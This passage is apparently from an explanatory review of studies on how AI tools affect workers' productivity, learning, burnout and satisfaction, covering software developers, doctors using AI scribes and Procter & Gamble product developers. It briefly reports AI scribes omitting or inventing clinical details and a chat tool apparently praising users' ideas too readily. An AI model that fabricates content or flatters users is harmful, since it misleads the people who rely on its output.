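Feng and colleagues surveyed 442 developers, recruited largely through open-source communities. They used the job demands–resources model, in which people burn out when a job's demands exceed what its resources help them handle. They counted workload and pressure to use AI as demands, and autonomy and support for learning about AI as resources.

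Developers who scored one standard deviation higher on demands scored about 0.40 standard deviations higher on burnout, with resources and attitudes to AI held constant. Those with one standard deviation more resources scored 0.36 standard deviations lower on burnout, and developers with a more positive view of AI also tended to have less of it. Workload mattered more than pressure to use AI, whose separate contribution was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.064), and autonomy mattered more than training.

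Feng and colleagues' model does not support their conclusion that adopting AI heightens burnout by increasing demands. The model did not include how often people used AI, and the sample questions on workload were about the job in general. The burnout scale also included a question about whether the workload was manageable, so an overworked developer would score high on both workload and burnout with or without AI. The study better supports the older finding that people with too much work and too little say over it are more likely to burn out.

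The written comments suggest how AI could contribute. One developer moved "mountains of work" with AI but described "losing my passion for the work". Another said "the tools are fine" but leaders now expected far too much. Others were content because they could use AI when they found it helpful and their targets had not changed. Developers in larger organisations reported more pressure to use AI and less autonomy, but they also had more support for learning it.

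Employers could lower the risk by not requiring a minimum amount of AI use and by not raising targets as soon as a tool saves time. They could also set aside some of the saved hours for code review, since developers would otherwise have to fit the extra checking into the same day.

### Developers who prefer directing agents

In the 2026 talk, Vella borrows an explanation from a fellow engineer for why the same tool delights some developers and saddens others. Some people mainly enjoy the result, and agents let them build more and see it working sooner. Others mainly enjoy working out the solution, and they may grieve when an agent does it for them. Vella thinks most people are somewhere in between and may have both reactions. This explanation is plausible, but Vella did not test it in the surveys.

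Many participants in those surveys said they enjoyed what AI let them do. One finished the first version of a project in hours instead of days. Another said mechanical jobs such as updating tests and adding translations took a tenth of the effort, and several felt able to take on languages and tools they did not know. Directing an AI also takes skill, because a developer has to break a problem into parts, notice when the AI's work no longer addresses it, and decide which solution will still make sense in a year. An agent could make more of the day interesting for developers who always preferred design to typing, and so strengthen their sense of competence.

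In the talk, Vella reports that engineers who felt confident building software with AI were more than ten times as likely to report higher productivity gains. Confidence predicted gains better than seniority or choice of tool did. Vella finds this encouraging because people can build confidence by experimenting. But people could also become confident because AI happens to work well on their kind of project.

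The strongest sign that developers like these tools is their behaviour. In August 2025, METR began a trial that paid developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects but required them to do about half of their tasks without AI. More developers than before did not want to take part on those terms. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Another hesitated when METR invited them back, explaining, "I really like using AI!"

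People gave up money or time to make these choices, which makes the choices stronger evidence than survey ratings. But they don't show whether developers enjoy directing agents or have come to dislike working without them. One developer compared working the old way to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That sounds like the contrast effect that may have made solo work dull for the office workers in the short writing experiments.

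### Three company trials of code completion

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three trials in which companies gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest.

| | Microsoft | Accenture | Unnamed electronics manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 1,746 | 320 | 3,054 |
| Trial period | September 2022 to April 2023 | July to December 2023 | September to October 2023 |
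| Who got access first | About half | 61% | Teams in a random order |

In a combined analysis of 4,867 developers, using Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. The developers' output varied so much from week to week that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and gained more from it. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, as published in *Management Science*, also reports that the results differed between the companies.

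The 26% applies only to people who used Copilot because their company offered it. At Microsoft, 8.5% of those offered it signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing developers with access to those without it would therefore understate the effect of using the tool. Suppose access raises average output by 10% and leads an additional 40 out of every 100 developers to use the tool. If the tool affects only its users, those additional users must have gained an average of 10% / 0.4 = 25%. Cui and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation.

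A completed task here is a pull request, a proposed change that usually goes to a colleague for review. Counting pull requests is better than asking people how productive they feel, but developers can raise the count by splitting the same work into smaller requests. A second measure, the number of saved changes, rose by 14%, which could be due to chance. The main analysis did not examine whether developers enjoyed the work or how much longer their reviewers spent on it.

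### Slower, but feeling faster

METR's first trial, from February to June 2025, gave a very different result. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers believed AI had shortened their tasks by 20%.

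Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without AI, which overestimates the unaided time by nearly half. This mistake is easy to make because developers rarely do the same task both with and without AI, and waiting for an AI may feel shorter than writing code.

The first trial covered a few developers who knew their projects well and used tools from early 2025, so it does not show that AI slows developers down today. The second trial had 57 developers, including ten from the first, and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Either result could be due to chance.

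METR thinks the real time savings were probably larger, because the trial tended to miss the developers and tasks that AI could help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour, which may have put off other developers. Time had become harder to measure too, since some developers worked on one task while an agent worked on another. Comparing the hours spent on a task also doesn't show that some developers chose different kinds of task because of what agents do well, or wrote more tests and documentation when they had AI.

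*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the same data, estimates that AI made tasks 6% faster overall and 12% faster where developers had predicted that it would save substantial time. Developers may therefore have some idea of which tasks suit AI, even if they misjudge how much time it saves.

No single figure shows how much time AI saves developers. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 usable studies of developers' productivity. Nine measured how long tasks took, four counted saved changes, and one counted lines of code. A tool can easily look good on one measure and poor on another. For example, an agent that writes long-winded code increases the line count whether or not it saves time.

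### What satisfaction can tell an employer

METR's first trial suggests that developers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them, so the fact that 84% felt more productive is not good evidence that teams deliver more. What those people said about enjoying the work or losing concentration is still credible, because developers are the best authority on their own experience.

Satisfaction and speed also need not change together. In Vella and Blincoe's surveys, people whose experience of the work got worse were no more likely than others to report a fall in productivity. A manager who watched only productivity ratings would have missed the developers who were losing their concentration. If a tool made work easier but slower, satisfaction ratings alone might not show it. Some employers might accept slower work if the greater ease keeps good developers from leaving, but they should know they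 are making that trade.

An employer who wants to know about speed has to measure it. The electronics manufacturer's approach is practical because every team eventually got the tool and nobody had to give it up. An employer could compare teams that have an agent with those still waiting for one, count later failures and corrections as well as finished tasks, and ask separately how people felt. This comparison is harder once everyone uses AI. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which everyone does the same fixed tasks. A company could run a similar short trial on a few routine jobs, provided it doesn't use the results to rank individuals.

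### Learning a new library with AI

Many developers learned to check code by writing it and fixing their own mistakes. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people still learn when an AI helps them. They hired 52 developers, mostly junior, who regularly programmed in Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once.

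Participants had 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, as fast as they could. Half had a chat assistant that could write the full solution on request. It ran GPT-4o, by then an older model. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which tested them on the ideas behind Trio, reading code and finding errors, but not on writing code.

Participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was statistically significant (P = 0.01). The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had run into more errors while coding and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find errors.

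Participants with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference could be due to chance. Some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The average may understate the benefit, since everyone with AI finished both programs in time, while four of the 26 participants without it did not.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

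| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
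| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

People who asked the AI only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who handed everything over to it, and scored about as well as people without AI. The two highest scorers let the AI write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result. This is encouraging for developers who work with agents, because it suggests they might learn from code they did not write.

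This evidence is only suggestive, though. Some of the groups are tiny, and abler developers may have asked better questions, since participants chose how to use the AI. The quiz also came straight after the task, so it did not measure what anyone remembered a month later. Anthropic, which sells an agent, expects agents to harm learning more than this chat assistant did. An agent needs fewer questions from the user, and at least some participants seem to have thought about the problem while writing theirs.

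Satisfaction would have been a poor guide here too. Both groups said they had enjoyed the task, and the group with AI found it easier. But the AI group also reported learning less, so a manager might have noticed a problem by asking about learning rather than enjoyment.

In the first pilot of the experiment, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second pilot, after stricter warnings. If a company bans AI during training, some developers may use it anyway. The company could instead give new developers a tool that explains its code and asks them to predict what the code does before they accept it. Claude Code and ChatGPT already have learning modes meant to build understanding, but Shen and Tamkin did not test them.

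The extra minutes are not always worth it. A developer who needs a library once, for a script that nobody will maintain, loses little by having an agent write everything. A junior developer who will spend the next few years approving an agent's changes to a payment system has much more reason to learn how that system works, and the employer has good reason to pay for the time.

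## Doctors' notes: handing over paperwork

Many software developers wanted AI to take over the chores around their craft, but not the craft itself. AI scribes come close to this for doctors, because they write up consultations while doctors still do the medical work. Clinicians who tried one reported less burnout and mental strain, although most saved only minutes a day.

Few doctors would miss typing notes. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson, Meeker and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which physicians spent more than half their workday on electronic health records and only a quarter face to face with patients.

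### How an AI scribe works

The clinician selects the patient from the day's schedule, asks permission to record and then talks to the patient as usual. As soon as the recording ends, a language model turns it into a draft note in the standard medical format. The clinician reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The scribe that Olson and colleagues studied, made by Abridge, lets clinicians highlight part of the note to see the matching transcript or hear the original audio.

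Dictation software only transcribes what a doctor dictates, while an AI scribe must also work out which parts of a conversation matter. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of medical AI, a scribe can therefore leave out details, attribute a statement to the wrong person or make something up. The scribe automates the first draft but augments the job as a whole, since the clinician still examines the patient, chooses the treatment and is responsible for the note.

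### Two randomised trials and a before-and-after study

For *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Paul Lukac and colleagues at UCLA assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users cut their average time per note by 41 seconds, from four and a half minutes. But physicians without a scribe also got 18 seconds faster, so Nabla saved only about 23 seconds per note, or less than eight minutes on a day with 20 patients. DAX saved no detectable time.

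These averages understate how much time a scribe can save per note, because physicians used the tools in only about 30% of visits. If Nabla made no difference to the other visits, it saved about 78 seconds on each note it drafted. The physicians probably chose visits that suited the tool, though, so using it for every visit might save less per note.

At UW Health in Wisconsin, 66 clinicians were randomly assigned to start using Abridge's AI scribe in week 1, 7 or 13 of a 24-week trial. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that the clinicians used it for a median of 71% of notes. They spent 21 fewer minutes a day on notes and 30 fewer minutes working after hours, according to a summary by Rethinking Clinical Trials. The after-hours figure is shaky, because it shrank to about 11 minutes and could have been due to chance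 when Afshar and Baumann left out the most extreme 3% of observations.

Olson and colleagues surveyed 263 clinicians at six American health systems before and after 30 days with the same company's scribe.

| | UCLA | UW Health | Six health systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 263 |
| Duration | Two months | 24 weeks | 30 days |
| Compared with | Physicians without a scribe | Clinicians still waiting for one | The same clinicians beforehand |
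| Time saved | 23 seconds per note with Nabla, no clear saving with DAX | 21 minutes a day on notes | 11 minutes a day after hours, by their own estimate |
| Burnout | Scores about 7% better | High exhaustion fell from 56% to 35% of clinicians | Burnout fell from 52% to 39% of clinicians |
| Mental load | Down 40 points out of 400 with DAX, 32 with Nabla | Lower, according to interviews | Down from 7.1 to 4.5 out of 10 |
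| Attention to patients | Better, according to physicians | Better, according to interviews | Up from 6.5 to 8.6 out of 10 |

The before-and-after study has the most striking figures but the weakest design. It had no control group, and only 60% of participants completed both surveys. The surveys were not anonymous, and Abridge sent them at five of the six health systems. Some Abridge employees also co-wrote the paper, although two independent researchers did the analysis. The drop in burnout looks larger because it counts people who crossed a threshold, while average burnout fell by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

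The randomised trials are more convincing, but everyone in them knew who had a scribe. Participants who had hoped for one may have felt worse because they had to wait. The UCLA team treated well-being as a secondary outcome, and Nabla's effects on mental load and exhaustion were of borderline statistical significance.

The UW Health trial also measured professional fulfilment, or whether work feels satisfying and worthwhile, which is closer to motivation than burnout is. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that covers the trial, reports that burnout fell by 0.44 points while fulfilment rose by only 0.14, both on five-point scales. The rise narrowly missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. But the share of clinicians with high fulfilment grew from 26% to 42%, so some gain is likely. Still, the scribe seems to have reduced burnout more than it made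 the rest of clinicians' work rewarding.

### Larger studies in 2026

Over more than two years, a study of five American institutions compared about 1,800 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with nearly 6,800 who did not. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes a day on documentation, or 10% less. Their total time in the electronic health record fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent some of the saved time on other tasks in the record. Work outside normal hours did not clearly change.

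Clinicians who used a scribe in more than half their visits saved three times as much documentation time, but only 32% of adopters used it that often. Hospitals could try to persuade the rest to use it more, though the frequent users may have had patients for whom scribes work best. TIME quotes a paediatrician whose visits consist mostly of physical examinations, which a recording can't capture, and a palliative care doctor who found that the tool handled psychosocial and spiritual matters badly.

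*Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at Duke University in which 160 clinicians tried two scribes in a random order. Burnout fell with both. One scribe saved about three more minutes a day than the other, but neither had much effect on "pajama time", the work that doctors do at home in the evening. Nobody was assigned to work without a scribe, so the trial is better evidence of how the two products differ than of how much having a scribe helps.

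A 2026 meta-analysis, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, covers 13 studies of scribes and rates the certainty of the evidence as limited, partly because two companies' products dominate it. The results vary so much that a hospital introducing a scribe could plausibly see no change in burnout.

### Why doctors feel better when they save so little time

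Results for the two scribes in the UCLA trial suggest that saving time isn't the main reason burnout fell. DAX saved no detectable time, yet its users improved at least as much as Nabla's on burnout, mental load and exhaustion. Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the five-institution study, also thinks the minutes saved are unlikely to fully explain the drop in burnout.

A better explanation is that the scribe changes what doctors do during the visit. A doctor who types while a patient talks has to listen, choose words and look at a screen at once. One who leaves the notes until the end of the clinic has to remember a dozen conversations. Correcting the scribe's draft might take nearly as long as writing a note but take much less memory and concentration.

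*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026) reports on nine clinicians in Singapore whom observers timed during 169 consultations, some with a scribe and some without. With the scribe, eye contact rose from 70% to 77% of the consultation and documentation took 4.5 minutes instead of 5.3. The length of the visit did not clearly change. The extra eye contact comes to less than a minute per patient, but 27 of the 39 patients surveyed agreed that their doctor had focused on them more.

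This is one of the few places where the evidence on attention goes beyond doctors' self-reports. It also fits self-determination theory, because the scribe gives doctors more contact with patients, which supports relatedness, and leaves them all the decisions that give them autonomy. The radiotherapy planners who feared becoming "button-pushers", by contrast, had handed over a task that used their expertise.

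Some of the improvement may have little to do with what the tool does. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a 90-day trial that randomly assigned 284 clinicians to work with or without a different tool, which summarised patients' records. Those with the tool used only 14% of the summaries and saved 1.2 seconds per encounter, and most had concerns about accuracy or other limitations. Yet work exhaustion fell by 0.24 points on a four-point scale, about the same as with Nabla at UCLA.

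A few summaries may have helped a lot with the most complicated patients. But it seems at least as likely that people give more cheerful answers for a while when they get a new tool and know that others haven't. Researchers could test this by giving the control group something new too, such as better note templates.

Interviews at UW Health suggest that clinicians valued the scribe for more than its novelty. Nearly all of the ten people interviewed after the trial said they would be disappointed, or would even consider leaving, if the hospital took it away. But they were volunteers who had to be willing to use the scribe to take part.

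Relief from paperwork may also let some doctors enjoy medicine more. In *Ambient Documentation Technology in Clinician Experience of Documentation Burden and Burnout*, clinicians described more joy in their practice. At Emory, one of the two health systems surveyed, the share who said documentation was good for their well-being rose from 1.6% to 32.3%. But few people answered the surveys, and the researchers acknowledge that enthusiasts may have been the most likely to reply.

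### Errors and the cost of checking

Physicians in the UCLA trial said the drafts "occasionally" contained clinically significant errors, and they reported one mild safety incident. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns. Omissions are harder to spot than wrong pronouns. If a patient mentions chest pain on the way out and the draft omits it, the doctor will notice only if they remember the remark. Links to the transcript help doctors check what the note says, but don't help them find what is missing. Doctors should therefore check drafts soon after the visit, while they still remember it.

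Careful checking uses up much of the time that AI drafts save. Suppose a note takes four and a half minutes to write, while a doctor can skim an AI draft in one and a half minutes or check it properly in four. Over 20 patients, skimming saves an hour and proper checking saves ten minutes. The small savings in the trials may therefore be partly good news, since we would expect them if doctors were reading the drafts carefully. If a hospital's doctors suddenly began saving an hour a day each, the hospital should find out whether they were still reading the drafts carefully.

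As AI scribes improve, doctors will have less reason to check the notes, like the recruiters who had an accurate tool. That may be fine for most notes. A hospital could ask doctors to focus their checking on drugs, doses, allergies and follow-up plans, where an error is most likely to harm someone.

Simulations show larger time savings. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* found that documentation time fell by 69% in simulated primary care visits, but the visits overall were not significantly shorter once time spent reviewing and editing notes was included. Real clinics also have interruptions, patients who decline to be recorded and doctors who forget to switch the scribe on.

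The benefit also depends on what the AI scribe replaces. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that emergency doctors in a pilot spent 4.3 minutes on an adult patient's notes with an AI scribe, compared with 1.8 minutes with a human scribe. A human scribe can ask questions on the spot and learn how a particular doctor likes notes written.

Notes may also get longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study with that result. The writer saves time, but the next doctor has more to read, and a hospital that measures only writing time won't notice. Shorter templates could help.

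### Where the saved time goes

An employer can leave the saved time to the doctor or fill it with more patients. At the five American institutions, adopters saw half a patient more per week. A clinician with 40 scheduled hours a week would have saved about 65 minutes in the record, and half of a 20-minute visit takes 10 minutes, so most of the saved time did not go into extra appointments.

Emergency departments may be different. Digital Health's *Major NHS AI-scribe trial shows ‘transformative’ patient benefits* reports that direct interaction with patients rose by 23.5% in an English trial across nine sites. At one London hospital, emergency clinicians also saw 13.4% more patients per shift, according to the website Concordance. That is about two more for a clinician who would otherwise see 15. This helps waiting patients, but each extra patient requires more decisions, which are more tiring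 than the typing they replace. If hospitals raise their targets to match, the drop in burnout could disappear.

The extra visits at the five institutions brought in only $167 a month per adopter, so a manager who wants the AI scribe to pay for itself may ask for more visits. UW Health saved $4.4 million by reducing the number of its clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write notes remotely, from 250 to 35. Those savings came from cutting other people's paid work on a task that doctors were glad to give up.

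### The thinking done while writing

Writing a note involves medical reasoning. To write that a patient's breathlessness is probably asthma, a doctor has to weigh the evidence for asthma against the evidence for heart failure, and may then realise that they never asked about swollen ankles. A fluent AI draft can hide that gap. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* lists the long-term cognitive impact of scribes among the questions that need research. Trainees probably have the most to lose, since they are still learning how to turn a patient's story into a diagnosis.

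The trials did not test whether doctors reasoned worse with a scribe. Evaluations of nearly 8,000 notes at UW Health weakly suggest that drafts need the most help with synthesis, or bringing information together. Synthesis scored an average of 3.97 out of 5, while accuracy, thoroughness and usefulness all scored at least 4.4.

As a precaution, the scribe could draft the history while the doctor supplies the assessment and plan. The doctor could say these aloud before the patient leaves. That takes little time, makes the doctor commit to a view before seeing the draft and gives the scribe something definite to record. It might also benefit patients. Some at UW Health told interviewers that they got clearer explanations when their clinician used the scribe. Nobody has tested this division of work against a scribe that drafts everything.

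### Two hours less email

In a six-month field experiment with 7,137 knowledge workers at 66 firms, researchers randomly chose who could use a generative AI tool inside the programs they already had for email, meetings and writing. In the second half of the experiment, 80% of those with access used it. These users spent two fewer hours a week on email and less time working outside regular hours.

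That is a larger saving than most of the scribe studies found, and getting an evening back is a real benefit. But the researchers detected no change in how many tasks people did or in the mix of tasks, so there was no sign that staff used the time saved for more interesting work, as employers often hope.

This is probably because people can answer email faster on their own, but they can't give themselves a new project or drop a weekly meeting without their colleagues' agreement. An employer who wants jobs to become more interesting will probably have to reassign work as well as provide the tool. The experiment's time-use results also can't show whether people enjoyed their jobs more.

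### Does AI usually take the drudgery?

Scribes take over dull work, as many people expect AI to do, but there are signs that other AI tools may take over work people enjoy. In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that tasks workers associated with happiness, creativity and a sense of agency were more likely to be exposed to AI, meaning that current or near-future systems could plausibly do them or greatly speed them up. The less exposed tasks tended to involve relationships, emotional awareness and meeting people in person.

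The researchers started with a US government database that breaks occupations into tasks. They asked 202 workers to rate 171 tasks, mostly done on a computer, and kept only tasks that at least three participants knew well. The questions included whether a task felt valuable, pointless or free. Language models then imitated the workers' ratings for 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

Ranjit and colleagues measured exposure with an index that links tasks to AI patents, and counted a task as exposed if it scored in the top quarter. Patents show what inventors thought worth protecting, which may differ from what employers buy. The cut-off is also relative, so it would label the same share of tasks as exposed whether AI could do half of all work or almost none.

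About 98% of the tasks have only simulated ratings. The models agreed moderately to highly with people on the tasks that both had rated, but the researchers chose those tasks partly because they were familiar and frequent, so this doesn't guarantee agreement on obscure ones. A model asked how an archivist feels about cataloguing may repeat what people generally write about archivists. The 171 tasks with human ratings are therefore the better evidence.

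Exposure is also different from use. An architect's sketching may be highly exposed, but the architect can refuse to hand it over, or use AI to try more ideas and enjoy the work more. A doctor's diagnosis and notes could both count as exposed, but hospitals bought scribes for the notes, and doctors were pleased. The study is best read as a warning that AI won't automatically be applied to the dull tasks, so somebody has to ask workers which tasks those are. A surgeon and a psychiatrist in the same hospital may give different answers.

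Ranjit and colleagues also asked 197 developers what traits they would give an AI system for the same tasks, and asked the workers what traits they wanted. Developers favoured systems that were polite, strict and imaginative, while workers preferred straightforward, tolerant and practical ones. Both groups wanted systems that adapt to the user.

The gap may be weak evidence about the companies that make workplace AI, because the researchers recruited developers online who worked in fields such as coding or systems administration and used AI at least weekly. Many of them may never have designed a tool for an accountant, for example. The workers' preferences are still useful regardless of the gap. For a scribe, being straightforward could mean marking a dose it didn't pick up clearly so that the doctor checks it, instead of presenting a guess in a smooth sentence.

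## Product developers and scientists: better mood, and a discredited study

Many skilled workers would rather hand over paperwork than the work of coming up with ideas. Yet product developers at Procter & Gamble who shared that work with AI for a day produced better proposals and felt more enthusiastic than colleagues without it. MIT has disowned a widely cited paper, written by a student there, which reported that AI made materials scientists more productive but less satisfied, so the paper is not reliable evidence.

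### Four ways to develop a product

Dell'Acqua, who had earlier tested the recruiters, ran the Procter & Gamble experiment with a larger team between May and July 2024. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the work of 791 employees, some in commercial jobs and others in research and development (R&D). They had been with the company for about 11 years on average.

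Each participant spent a day in an online workshop on a real problem from their own part of the business, such as baby care or grooming. They thought of five ideas, chose one and developed it into a proposal. Participants had a reason to try, because the best proposals would go to the heads of their business units.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one commercial and one R&D employee, which is how the company usually staffs the early stages of a product. The AI was a chat tool based on GPT-4 or GPT-4o, both now old models, and its users got an hour of training. The researchers did not tell participants that other groups existed.

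Experts scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how. In the table, quality and emotions are in standard deviations relative to people who worked alone without AI. An asterisk marks differences from that group that could easily be due to chance.

| | Alone, no AI | Pair, no AI | Alone with AI | Pair with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 154 | 230 | 155 | 252 |
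| Quality | – | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Proposals in the top tenth | 5.8% | 9.5%* | 7.7%* | 15.0% |
| Time spent | – | About the same | 16.4% less | 12.7% less |
| Positive emotions | – | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Negative emotions | – | +0.14* | −0.23 | −0.24 |

The time savings appear in an earlier working paper, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025), but not in the main text of the 2026 article, so they deserve less weight than the other results.

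People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it, and scored nearly 10% higher than people working alone without AI. Pairs gained less from AI, and their improvement over pairs without it could be due to chance (P = 0.24).

Proposals written with AI were also more than twice as long. For people working alone, they ran to nearly 900 words with AI and about 380 without it. But length doesn't seem to explain the higher scores. Among proposals written without AI, longer ones did not score better, and AI had already improved the five short ideas that people started with.

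Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an outstanding proposal, but they used twice as many people. If two employees work separately with AI and each has a 7.7% chance of reaching the top tenth, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.923², or about 15%, the same as for a pair. An employer who wants a few excellent ideas could therefore have people work in pairs or separately, provided someone can recognise the excellent ideas.

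### Reaching beyond one's specialty

Without AI, people who worked alone mostly stayed within their own field. R&D staff proposed technical solutions, such as a new material, and commercial staff proposed ideas about the market. The experts rated how technical each proposal was on a scale from 1 to 7. The two professions' ratings differed clearly without AI, but the difference disappeared with it.

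AI may also have made pairs more balanced. Proposals from pairs without AI tended to be either technical or commercial, perhaps because one partner's view dominated. With AI, more of them fell in between. But the change was modest. The researchers used a coefficient that usually suggests two separate clusters when it is above about 0.555. It was 0.564 for pairs without AI, only just above that threshold, and 0.482 for pairs with AI.

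Employees who rarely developed products also benefited. When they worked alone, AI raised the quality of their proposals by 0.32 standard deviations, while working in pairs without AI brought them almost no gain. That could help a company whose specialists struggle to find time to meet. However, a commercial employee who uses AI to write a plausible technical proposal may not be able to tell whether it would work. Feasibility scores did not differ significantly between the groups, which is reassuring, but nobody tried to build the products.

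Although each employee ranged more widely, proposals written with AI also resembled one another more in content, as the AI-assisted short stories did.

### Choosing the best idea

AI users were worse at recognising their own best idea. They chose the one experts rated highest about 37% of the time, compared with about 50% for pairs without AI. Choosing at random would succeed 20% of the time. AI users still had better proposals in the end, because their ideas were better to begin with.

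Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI praised people's ideas too readily, whereas a colleague would have raised objections. People may also have understood the AI's ideas less well than their own. The experiment tested neither explanation.

A simple response would be for people to generate ideas with AI, then close the chat and choose among them with a colleague. Nobody has compared this with using AI throughout, but it would take little extra time and would leave people an important decision and someone to discuss it with.

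### Why did people feel better?

Participants rated their positive emotions (enthusiasm, energy and excitement) and negative emotions (anxiety, frustration and distress) before and after the task. If the changes in these ratings followed a normal distribution, the average person working alone with AI had a more favorable change in positive emotions than about two-thirds of those working alone without it.

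The drop in negative emotions was smaller and less certain. For pairs, it was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as seniority and earlier AI use.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues attribute the better mood to the tool's use of ordinary language. A chatbot answers at once, builds on what the user has written and is usually encouraging, so using it can feel a little like working with a colleague. This explanation is plausible but untested, because everyone with AI had the same kind of chat tool. Researchers could test it by giving some people the same suggestions as a plain list.

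People may also have enjoyed working outside their specialty, which could make them feel more competent. Their proposals did become more balanced, but the researchers did not report whether the people who moved furthest from their specialty felt best. AI users' lower expectations count against this explanation. They were 9.2 percentage points less likely than people working alone without AI to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth, although their proposals were better on average. Perhaps they credited the AI, or assumed that everyone else had it too.

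Participants also kept a whole problem, from the first idea to the finished proposal, which gives work more task identity in the job characteristics model. This might explain why AI did not spoil the work, as it seems to have done for the story writers who could only approve ChatGPT's plots, though that interpretation rests on two very different experiments. It can't explain why people with AI felt better than those without it, because both groups had a whole problem.

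Some of the good mood may have been relief at getting a long document for little effort, since many participants kept more than 75% of the AI's sentences in their final proposal. Passive users in the office-writing study also enjoyed that shortcut. But participants who kept the AI's sentences weren't necessarily passive, since they may have spent an hour directing and questioning it. Others kept none of its sentences and used it only to develop or check their ideas. The researchers did not report whether these people felt differently or measure participants' sense of ownership.

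Participants had also signed up partly to learn about generative AI. Those who worked without it may have been disappointed, which would make the AI groups look happier by comparison. They didn't know about the other groups, though, so they had less reason for envy than the doctors waiting for a scribe.

### How far one workshop can go

The experiment measured how people felt right after one task. Enthusiasm and energy are part of engagement, but the experiment did not measure intrinsic motivation or whether people put more effort into their work the following week. The better mood may also fade, as the rise in job satisfaction did in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment.

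Novelty may have helped, although most of these employees already had access to ChatGPT at work and described themselves as moderate users. The researchers think more practice and tools designed for teams could increase the benefits. More practice could also make the tool less exciting.

After the main task, people who had worked without AI received the training and did the task again with AI. No one was assigned to work with AI first and then without it, so the workshop can't show whether these professionals would have lost interest on a later unaided task, as office workers did.

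One day is also weak evidence on whether AI can replace colleagues. People working alone with AI felt at least as good as people in pairs without it, but most of the partners barely knew each other and met only on a screen. Long-standing colleagues offer support and friendship that strangers can't develop in a day. Pairs with AI had the largest rise in positive emotions, though given the reported margins of error, their lead over people working alone with AI could be due to chance.

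Four of the researchers worked for Procter & Gamble, which had also funded the team's Harvard institute, and another had been a paid consultant to the company. The researchers registered their main questions about quality and expertise in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favourable results. They also listed emotions as a variable of interest but did not predict the effect, so that finding is more exploratory.

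### The paper on materials scientists

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an MIT economics PhD student, posted a paper called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an AI tool at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the paper claimed that teams with the tool produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and created 17% more product innovations.

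It also claimed that 82% of the scientists had become less satisfied with their work, supposedly because AI had taken over much of the creative work of proposing materials and left them to judge its suggestions. The study seemed to be ideal evidence of how AI affects skilled workers because it reported both large gains in output and serious harm to motivation.

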